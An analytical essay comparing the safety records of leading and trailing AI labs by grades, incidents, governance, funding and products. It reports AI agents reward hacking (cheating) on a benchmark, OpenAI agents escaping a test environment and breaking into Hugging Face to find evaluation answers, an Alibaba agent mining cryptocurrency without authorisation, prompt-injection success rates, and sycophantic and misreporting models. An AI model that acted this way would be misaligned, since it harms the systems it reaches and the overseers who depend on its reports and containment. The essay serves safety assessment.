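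One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good result instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

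The worst result in iAfrica's account belongs to Google, even though this comparison looks like good evidence for a link between capability and safety. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, while its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent, according to Gray Swan. The difference between these two models is larger than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, and a single score for Google would hide it.

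The order changes again for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open-weight Nvidia model. These results, at least, give no sign that Gray Swan favoured its partner.

A low cheating rate may also partly reflect ability. An agent that can solve a task properly has less reason to cheat, so a stronger model could do better on this test even if its developer took no more care. To avoid this problem, researchers at the Center for AI Safety looked for benchmarks that measure traits that don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Without that precaution, the safety scores being compared with capability may partly measure capability.

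### Disclosure, national rules and open weights

The four labs that didn't return the institute's survey have the four lowest scores, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times. Answering the survey therefore separates high scores from low ones at least as well as having a leading model does.

Returning the survey helps a company's grade automatically, because it is one of the indicators and the answers give the experts more to credit. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer questions about safety. The grades can't distinguish between these explanations.

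Removing the information-sharing domain doesn't change the comparison much. Google's letter grades still average 1.8 across the other five domains and Meta's average 1.0, with the other trailing labs below 0.7. But the experts need disclosures to grade those domains too. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Some experts found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these labs had no reported cases of retaliation.

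Many indicators measure voluntary rules that companies write for themselves, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. The Chinese government requires algorithm filings, security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of these rules to help them judge Chinese companies fairly, and it accepts that the shortage of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect different expectations from regulators. For instance, the institute found no text watermarks at Anthropic, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have to follow a national standard.

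Differences in national rules don't account for every missing test, though. No binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon. As far as the public record shows, a Chinese lab that doesn't test for these risks isn't relying on a government test instead. The drop in scores below the top three companies also remains when the three Chinese companies are left out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three highest scores among the remaining six companies, which would happen by chance one time in 20. With so few companies, this is only moderate evidence.

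Open weights are another difference between the groups. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download their best models, which lack tamper-resistant safeguards. All three leaders keep the weights of their best models private, although OpenAI and Google have released the weights of weaker models. Open weights count against a company under one indicator, because users can remove the safeguards, but in its favour under another, because users can run the model without handing over their data. Both indicators belong to the current harms domain, and each expert decided how to weigh them.

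Releasing weights may well be reckless if a model is dangerous enough, since the developer can't take them back. But a company may also choose open weights to attract developers or to compete with better-known products. Being behind doesn't force a company to release the weights of its best models. Meta and xAI are both behind, and they keep theirs closed.

### Hazard grows with capability

The grades measure how much a lab does for safety, whereas recklessness, as defined at the start, also depends on the model's hazard. In a simplified form,

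recklessness = safeguards needed − safeguards in place

Suppose a leading lab's model needs 10 units of safeguards and has 7, while a trailing lab's model needs 5 and has 3. An expert applying the same standard to both would give the leading lab the better grade. Yet the leading lab is more reckless, because its model is 3 units short and the trailing lab's is only 2 units short.

The US government's actions in 2026 suggest that the difference in need is real. It asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott and colleagues. It had already directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about their cyber capabilities. A lab whose model can't find serious software vulnerabilities doesn't need the same restrictions.

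Attackers also have reason to prefer strong models. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about thirty targets, a few of which were breached. The Future of Life Institute lists this among Anthropic's safety incidents. A less capable tool might have had no such incident simply because it would have been less useful to the attackers.

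But a trailing lab can't use this argument unless it has tested its model. Meta tested Muse Spark and found that, without safeguards, it reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. So a model from outside the top three can already need strong protection. The institute found no published tests of the biological or cyber capabilities of DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but if it didn't, it had no good basis for assuming the model was weak enough to release openly.

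If a trailing lab catches up without adding safeguards, its shortfall grows. In the example, if the lab improves its model until it needs 9 units of safeguards and still has only 3, the shortfall rises from 2 to 6. A low grade may therefore be more useful for predicting the risk from next year's model than for judging this year's. This is a reason to worry about weak safety practices at a trailing lab even if they are proportionate today, but it isn't evidence that the lab adopted them because it was behind.

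The leading labs have promised less as their models have become more dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Russell commented that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they had fewer commitments that experts could see them weaken.

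### Incidents during testing and training

Using incidents to measure carelessness would nearly reverse the safety ranking, even though incidents seem to avoid the problems with documents, since whether a model got into a system is a matter of fact. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four labs with the highest safety scores, reached outside systems without authorisation during testing or training.

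The best-known case is the security breach at Hugging Face. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes it as an example of reward hacking, in which OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the platform while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A few months later, another OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have improved its training in the meantime, or the breach and the tests may have involved situations too different for one to predict the other.

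Part of the explanation could also be the number of runs. The number of incidents that become public is roughly

runs × chance of an incident per run × chance that the lab notices × chance that it reports

Suppose a leading lab runs 1,000 risky tests and 1 per cent go wrong. The lab notices 90 per cent of the failures and reports 90 per cent of those, so about 8 incidents become public. A trailing lab runs 100 such tests and 4 per cent go wrong, but it notices only half of the failures and reports a quarter of those, so on average half an incident becomes public. Each of the trailing lab's tests is four times as likely to go wrong, yet the leader has about 16 times as many publicly known incidents.

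Capability affects the second factor, because an agent has to be good at cyberattacks to break into a well-protected system. Testing affects the first factor, because a lab that never tests whether its agents can carry out attacks can't have an accident during such a test. It may still discover after release that they can. Labs also earn credit on the index for testing dangerous capabilities, so the same work can improve a lab's grade and add to its list of incidents.

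An incident at Alibaba shows that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to cause a safety incident. During a training run, a fairly small agent made an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's firewall detected the activity before the research team did. Alibaba's researchers then described the incident in a paper, and the index's experts gave the company credit for handling it properly. If the paper had left the incident out, Alibaba's public record would look cleaner.

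None of this excuses the leaders. A lab that tests a stronger agent needs stronger containment, and a break-in means that the containment failed. If the leaders were hurrying because their rivals were close, the incidents would support the neck-and-neck claim. A list of incidents can't show whether they were, because it leaves out the number of test runs at each lab, the precautions the lab took, and how both changed as the race became closer.

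### Harm from products

Incidents involving ordinary users have a similar problem. The institute lists several lawsuits over deaths that families blame on ChatGPT, and others against Google. A chatbot with many more users will probably have more users in crisis, so a fair comparison would need to count serious failures per conversation. Some cases are also not about AI. One expert cited a $375 million penalty against Meta as a sign of poor child safety, but the jury's finding concerned Meta's platforms in general, and Meta had tried to keep chatbots out of the trial.

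Some failures are harder to attribute to a lab having many users. In early 2025, security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of being contacted. Requiring a password would have prevented the leak without holding back any research breakthrough.

xAI's record is worse. Researchers estimated that its Grok chatbot produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. The company first blamed users, then announced restrictions on X, and reporters found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Weak capability is no excuse here, because the model was clearly capable of causing the harm. This is much stronger evidence of recklessness than a missing whistleblowing policy.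 But allowing such images doesn't improve a model's score on a capability index, so it isn't an obvious way to catch up, unless xAI hoped that looser rules would bring in users it was losing to its rivals.

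## How trailing and leading labs differ in founders, governance, resources and products

Grok's images caused a public scandal partly because xAI shares an owner with X, the social network where people could post them. Anthropic and DeepSeek have no social network. Labs also differ in who founded them, who controls them and how much money they have. Any of these differences could give a trailing lab a bad safety record even if being behind had no effect on the record.

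### Late founders and cautious founders

If founders who started labs late cared less about safety, trailing labs would look reckless from their first day. The table lists what founders had said about catastrophic risk by the time they started their labs. It includes Meta as an established company that set up an AI lab.

| Lab | Start | Founder or leader | View of catastrophic risk before or at the start |
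|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI lab | 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg | No early warning; in 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday scenarios irresponsible |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei and six others | Larger models would keep improving and would need work on safety as well |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk | Called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Arthur Mensch and two others | No well-known warning |
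| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Spoke of curiosity and of reaching human-level AI, not of catastrophe |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and two others | Promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities |

Late entry alone predicts neither a lab's caution nor its position. The three youngest of the nine graded labs, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, have the three lowest safety scores, which would happen by chance once in 84 times and seems to support the suspicion about late founders. But Anthropic, the next youngest, has the highest score. Both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which is younger than all nine, started late in the name of safety. Meta had an AI lab two years before OpenAI existed, and it still trails.

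A lab's age explains little about whether it has published a safety framework, although young labs have had less time to write one. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when it was less than three years old. By June 2026, Mistral and DeepSeek were both older than Anthropic had been, but neither had published one, even though they could have borrowed from several existing frameworks.

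Founders' statements are a poor guide too. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. xAI now has a failing grade. Zuckerberg dismissed the fears behind such calls, yet Meta has the best grade of the trailing labs. The clearest evidence on Mistral comes from after its founding. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that its leaders consistently played down the risks of the most advanced AI. The institute also warns that reassuring words from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their commercial conduct.

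An analyst who measured caution by founders' statements would therefore rate Musk about as cautious as Amodei and Sutskever. Controlling for such a measure removes only part of the bias. In the earlier model, when late entrants are less cautious (δ = −0.5) and being behind has no effect, the observed slope is 0.4. If half the variance in the analyst's measure of caution is noise, controlling for that measure lowers the slope only to 0.22, even though the true effect is zero.

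### The founders of Anthropic

Amodei has said that the group that left OpenAI held two strong beliefs, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles. The first was that models would keep getting better with more computing power, almost without end. The second was that, besides scaling, models would need alignment, meaning work to give them the right values.

Critics in the AI safety community accept the first half of this account and doubt the second. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. He, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, all later founders of Anthropic, helped write a January 2020 paper on how language models improve with more data, size and computing power. The critics argue that this work showed every competitor what to do. According to journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted the company to scale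 its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately.

His defenders reply that somebody else would have scaled language models soon anyway, and that a careful group that gets ahead has time to make its models safe before releasing them. Hao's reporting weakens the first argument. Even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to invest heavily in one giant model, and the company changed course only after ChatGPT. The second argument depends on how long the lead lasts, and a group that publishes its methods shortens its own lead.

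If the critics are right, Anthropic's founders were cautious about releasing models but not about the pace of development. This matters for the correlation because a lab that combines the two earns good safety grades for its caution about release and stays near the front by developing quickly.

Belief in very powerful AI may also be a confound. People who expected it early had reason both to invest early, which put them ahead, and to worry early, which made them test for dangers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, named AI as his number one risk for the century in 2011, a year after the company started and well before most large firms took the idea seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI come from the same circle of researchers. What the founders believed ten or fifteen years ago could therefore explain part of the gap in safety grades between these three labs and the rest. Musk is an exception,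 since he shared the belief and the worry but founded xAI late.

### Who can stop a release

A founder's caution matters less if somebody else can overrule it, and a careless founder does less harm if somebody else can say no.

| Lab | Who controls most votes or the board | Who could stop a release | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders hold most votes; a trust elects most directors | Managers, or the board | Founders' special share; listed on the stock market in November 2026 |
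| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Managers, or a safety committee of the foundation's board | Became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most votes at Alphabet, its parent | Executives; no independent body is known | None of importance |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Executives, and ultimately Zuckerberg | None of importance |
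| xAI | Elon Musk | Executives, and ultimately Musk | Lost benefit status; merged with X, then with SpaceX |

Anthropic has the most elaborate governance structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It also has a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees at first elected one of five directors and were to elect a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

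The founders' power is newer. The seven founders own a single share through a company called Founder LLC, and that share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide.

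The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To stop a release he wanted, they would have to learn of it in time and then persuade or replace the directors they had elected. Those directors would then have to win a board vote, which they might well have lost in early October 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive had the casting vote.

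People also disagree about whether shareholders can get rid of the trust. Before the company went public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and suspected that it was in the trust agreement, which isn't public. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the new structure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board does have a committee on safety and risk. Its members in October were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

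At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the dangers of new models, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants them to lose that power. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can also halt a release, under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and reporting honestly on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions, so this decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted.

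The other three labs have fewer formal checks. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without executives' agreement. Meta is working on a procedure for employees to report breaches of its safety framework, but the reports would go to managers, including the chief AI officer. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a dangerous test result to release decisions.

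Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes at SpaceX before it went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing for US investors, states that he can elect the whole board as long as he keeps a majority of votes. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). xAI itself had been a benefit corporation in Nevada, where such companies must report on the good they do. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's lawyers still described it as one in May 2025, before the news that it had given up the status.

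Governance arrangements don't separate leading labs from trailing ones very well. Anthropic and SpaceX are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts them from some requirements for independent oversight, yet Anthropic has the best safety grade and SpaceX a failing one. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with those used by Musk and Zuckerberg. However, four founders have to agree at Anthropic, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg can each decide alone.

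Founder control also weakens one argument that being behind makes labs reckless. Shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg or Musk, so neither has to cut corners for fear of being replaced by investors, as managers of other trailing labs might. Pressure from shareholders is therefore least able to explain recklessness at Meta and xAI, two of the most common examples of reckless laggards. Being behind could still affect both men, since either may hate to lose and both have to attract staff and users. But anyone who blames their position for their conduct has to show that they would be more careful if they were leading.

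### Testing as a fixed cost

The cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities depends little on the size of the lab that made it. To find out whether a model helps people produce a biological weapon, a lab needs much the same specialists and experiments whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Economists call this a fixed cost. If testing costs *F* and a lab's yearly budget is *B*, testing takes *F*/*B* of that budget.

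Suppose a full set of tests costs $20 million per model, and two labs each release three models a year. Testing would take 0.6 per cent of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year, and 30 per cent of the budget of one that spends $200 million. The smaller lab has a strong reason to test less, even if its founders are just as cautious and it doesn't care about its place in the race. Since labs with small budgets also tend to produce weaker models, this creates a correlation between trailing and poor testing.

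The same is true of staff. The Future of Life Institute asked labs whether they have someone on duty around the clock to respond to an AI emergency. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, which is a tenth of the workforce at a lab with 50 employees and a thousandth at one with 5,000.

Still, a small lab can meet some of these costs. Z.ai told the institute that it had such a rota, had held a full emergency drill within the past year, and could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If this is true, a trailing lab has paid for some of the more expensive precautions but has not published a safety framework, which is cheap.

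Whistleblower rules also cost little, since a company mostly needs a document and an independent person to receive complaints. The institute scored these rules from 0 to 10, counting missing information as 0. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 5.4 and 5.7, and Meta scored 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. Neither a lack of money nor being behind is a good explanation for Alibaba's score, because Alibaba could easily afford better rules and Meta, which also trails, scored nearly as well as the leaders.

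Labs publish few figures on safety staff and testing budgets, and those few aren't comparable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, while OpenAI said the team remained. OpenAI was at or near the front on both occasions, so being far behind can't explain either change.

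The largest sum on record is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, with at least $1 billion of it due within a year of March 2026. AI resilience includes independent testing and safety research, but the foundation didn't say how it would divide the money, and the full amount overstates safety spending because it includes medical research.

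### Poor labs and trailing labs

Several trailing labs have plenty of money. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is more than Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The rest of the company could help cover these losses, so the lab can afford a safety team.

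xAI doesn't seem to have been short of computing power either. Anthropic, a leading lab, has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year. xAI may have been shorter of people. In March 2026, after many employees had left, Musk wrote that the lab was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Money can't immediately replace people who know how a lab's models work or how to test them.

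Google was rich when it trailed OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic also trailed OpenAI in its first years and had much less money than Google, yet it worked on its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the beginning. A trailing lab can therefore be well funded, and one with fairly little money can still work on safety.

A rough comparison of safety scores supports the same conclusion. Among the trailing labs, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud have wealthy parent companies or owners, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have fewer resources.

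| Group | Labs | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading, with ample money | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.32 |
| Trailing, with ample money | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | 0.95 |
| Trailing, with less money | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0.56 |
| Leading, with less money | None | – |

Among the trailing labs, those with more money score 0.39 higher on average. Among labs with ample money, the leaders score 1.37 higher on average than the trailing labs. The groups also differ in other ways, so these gaps don't show that position matters much more than money. With three labs in each group, changing a single grade could also move an average considerably.

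The empty fourth group is also a problem. No leading lab is short of money at the end of 2026, so we can't see how one would behave. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's funds at $131 billion in October, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Leading attracts money, and money helps a lab to lead, so the two are hard to separate in a comparison on one date. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it might become a leading lab that is short of money if its income fell sharply.

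### Products and visible failures

The tests a model needs depend partly on whether its weights are open. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as good as possible at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, to find out what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it didn't do this for the closed model GPT-5.5, and instead tested a version that doesn't refuse requests. Outsiders can't retrain GPT-5.5 in this way, which is a reason to test it differently.

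In this small within-lab comparison, the founders and owners were the same and OpenAI was near the front both times, but it tested the two products differently. An analyst who counted only this type of test would find OpenAI more careful with gpt-oss, the weaker model. Analysts should therefore compare open models with open models and closed models with closed models.

Developers also can't see misuse of open-weight models that people download and run themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons, and had stopped a group linked to Iran from using Claude to choose targets among US naval forces. Anthropic could find these cases because people use Claude through its servers. If the same people had downloaded a model from DeepSeek or Mistral, the developer would have had no record of their requests. A list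 of known misuse will therefore be longest for labs that watch their users closely, which leading labs can do for most of their strongest models because those models are closed.

Social networks have the opposite effect. When a chatbot on X produces something offensive, strangers see it and journalists can quote it, but a bank whose coding assistant makes a dangerous mistake may tell nobody. Suppose two equally careless labs each have 1,000 serious failures a year, one on a social network and the other inside companies. If half of the first lab's failures become public and only 1 per cent of the second's do, the first will have 500 known failures and the second 10.

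The type of customer also affects how much a lab loses by being careless. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses and from developers who use its programming tools, according to Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public*. A business that gives an AI agent access to its code may leave a supplier that causes a leak or break-in. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason for some kinds of caution that a lab selling entertainment doesn't have. It is a weaker reason to test for catastrophic risks, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

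Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, bring other dangers. A lab that earns money from long conversations has an incentive to make them hard to end, and some users will be lonely or very young. xAI launched animated companions in July 2025, and Meta's chatbots can also play this role, but neither product helps a lab build a stronger model. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

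Leading labs that sell to consumers have had similar trouble. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model flattered users too much. Some problems only appear in long conversations, so OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to the model's answers. A lab that sells mainly to programmers has less need for such tests, so lacking them wouldn't be a sign of recklessness.

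### Differences that came before the lag

The table shows which of these differences could result from falling behind, since an analyst shouldn't control for those.

| Difference | When it arose | Could it result from falling behind? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' beliefs about AI risk | Before the lab existed | No |
| Zuckerberg's control of Meta and Musk's of SpaceX | Before either company trained a large language model | No |
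| xAI's loss of benefit status | By 2025, while it trailed | Possibly |
| Meta's and Google's wealth | Before the AI race | No |
| A start-up's funds | Change with each round of investment | Yes |
| Safety staff | Change from month to month | Yes |
| Meta's social networks, and X | Before their owners' current AI labs | No |
| Open weights at DeepSeek and Mistral | From their first models | Not from losing ground, but possibly from starting behind |
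| Companion chatbots at xAI | 2025, while it trailed | Possibly |

The labs that started in 2023 have never led, so they have no period before they fell behind. Trailing can't have caused their founders' beliefs, but it may have shaped their plans. A founder who expects to start a year behind OpenAI may decide to give the model away because few people would pay for it. In that case, releasing the weights is a response to the lab's position, even though the lab has done so since its first model. Meta, by contrast, published the weights of its Llama models for years and then kept its strongest models closed, though it was trailing for most of that time.

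The changes in legal form are also hard to attribute to a lab's position in the race. xAI gave up its benefit status while it was behind, but OpenAI changed its form while it was leading, and Anthropic created its founders' special share after it had caught up. All three companies needed very large sums from investors, which may be a simpler explanation.

Statistical controls are of little use with only nine graded labs. A regression on lag, founders' beliefs, type of owner, the parent's wealth and main product would have at least six coefficients, including the constant. A more practical approach is to find two labs that are alike in most of these respects and compare them.

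Google and Meta are probably the most similar pair of leading and trailing labs. Both are old, rich companies that live mainly on advertising, their founders control the votes, and they keep their best models closed. Their safety scores are 2.01 and 1.32. With money, ownership and business this similar, the gap is 0.69, less than half the 1.56 gap between the average leading lab and the average trailing lab. The remaining gap could be an effect of being behind, but Google also bought a lab whose founders had worried about AI since about 2010, while Zuckerberg built his own.

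## When caution costs a lab its place

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Anthropic had already built chatbots and decided not to release them. These are the best-known cases of caution putting a lab behind. How much they prove depends on how much of the reason for waiting was safety, and on how far the two companies fell behind as a result.

### Why Google kept its chatbot in-house

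Google researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer worked on a chatbot first called Meena and later LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, they wanted to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into Google Assistant and show a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, and at least once said that the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in late 2021 to start their own company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, said the company considered releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea after he caused an internal controversy by concluding that the chatbot was sentient.

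Some of the reasons did concern safety, though the fears were about offensive and false answers rather than catastrophe. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that Google set a higher bar for quality, PPC Land reported. Chatbots of this kind also made things up.

Google was also cautious because it worried about its reputation. In Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, attributed this caution to worries about publicity and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether the company was falling behind, according to 9to5Google (2022). Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that executives answered that releasing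 chatbots too quickly could damage the brand.

Google also had money to lose. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, pointed out in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that people who get a complete answer at once have less need to click around the web, and so to use Google. Fox Business mentions no legal obstacle to a release.

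Both main witnesses have limits. Pichai has an interest in describing the delay as a matter of high standards, and Nemade stopped working on the chatbot in 2020. Google's next step is better evidence. On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced its own chatbot, Bard, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Google can hardly have fixed LaMDA's faults in those ten weeks, but it no longer had to be the first large company to take the criticism, and waiting had become riskier for its business. Reputation and business therefore probably mattered more than safety, although safety concerns may have been enough to stop the earliest versions.

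The delay explains only part of Google's later position. Pichai has guessed that Google might have shipped such a product about nine months later had events gone differently, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. That means spring 2023 if he was counting from the Lemoine affair, or late summer if from ChatGPT's launch. Either way, Google was months from a release. Its executives' earlier reluctance to pay for one giant model probably explains more of the 2023 gap than caution does.

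### Anthropic's first Claude

In a clearer case, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It waited to deploy Claude until it believed the model's lead over the best public models had shrunk.

Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision not to release to the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. Dario Amodei wanted more internal testing and feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. NDTV reported that in February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. He thought the delay had given the world a few more months.

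The decision improved Anthropic's reputation, since many people who worry about AI safety took it as proof that the company put safety before money. Nearly everything known about the motives comes from Anthropic, mostly from Amodei after the event. A start-up of about 50 people may also have lacked the staff and computing power to serve millions of users, which would have been an ordinary reason to wait. Still, Anthropic had no advertising business to protect, and it gave up a chance at fame and investment that most start-ups would have taken.

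Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, between six months and a year after training it. Some of that time would have gone into turning the model into a product anyway. If Amodei is right about the consumer market, the delay caused a lasting loss of customers. But Anthropic's models did not lag for long. In March 2024, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

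Withholding a finished model keeps it out of public rankings without making it any weaker, so an analyst who ranked labs by their released models in autumn 2022 would have left Anthropic out. The lab loses capability only indirectly, as customers, investors and researchers go elsewhere, whereas stopping training would reduce its capability directly.

### The price of testing

Safety tests themselves cost large labs very little. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked at what American AI safety bills would require, mainly that the biggest companies check whether their models can attack infrastructure or help cause mass deaths. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, have yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same and compared that with a training run costing $25 billion to $75 billion,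 so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost.

People who work in AI labs told Alexander that the larger burdens were complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 per cent of the cost of training. He thinks the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent.

His figures also allow a rough conversion from money into time. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If every further tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time *T*, then a requirement that raises the cost of training by a share *x* sets a lab back by

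delay = *T* · log₁₀(1 + *x*)

The delay is four to eight hours for an *x* of 0.001 and two to three days for an *x* of 0.01. Delays this short don't put any lab with a budget of this size at the back of the race. For a lab that spends $100 million on a training run, the same $25 million would add a quarter to the cost, and the formula gives a delay of five to ten weeks.

Alexander wanted to know whether regulation would make America lose the race with China, so he estimated the cost of the tests but not of responding to a bad result. A lab that finds a dangerous ability or a security flaw may have to stop work until it has dealt with the problem, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how long that takes.

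### The pauses of 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each project to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

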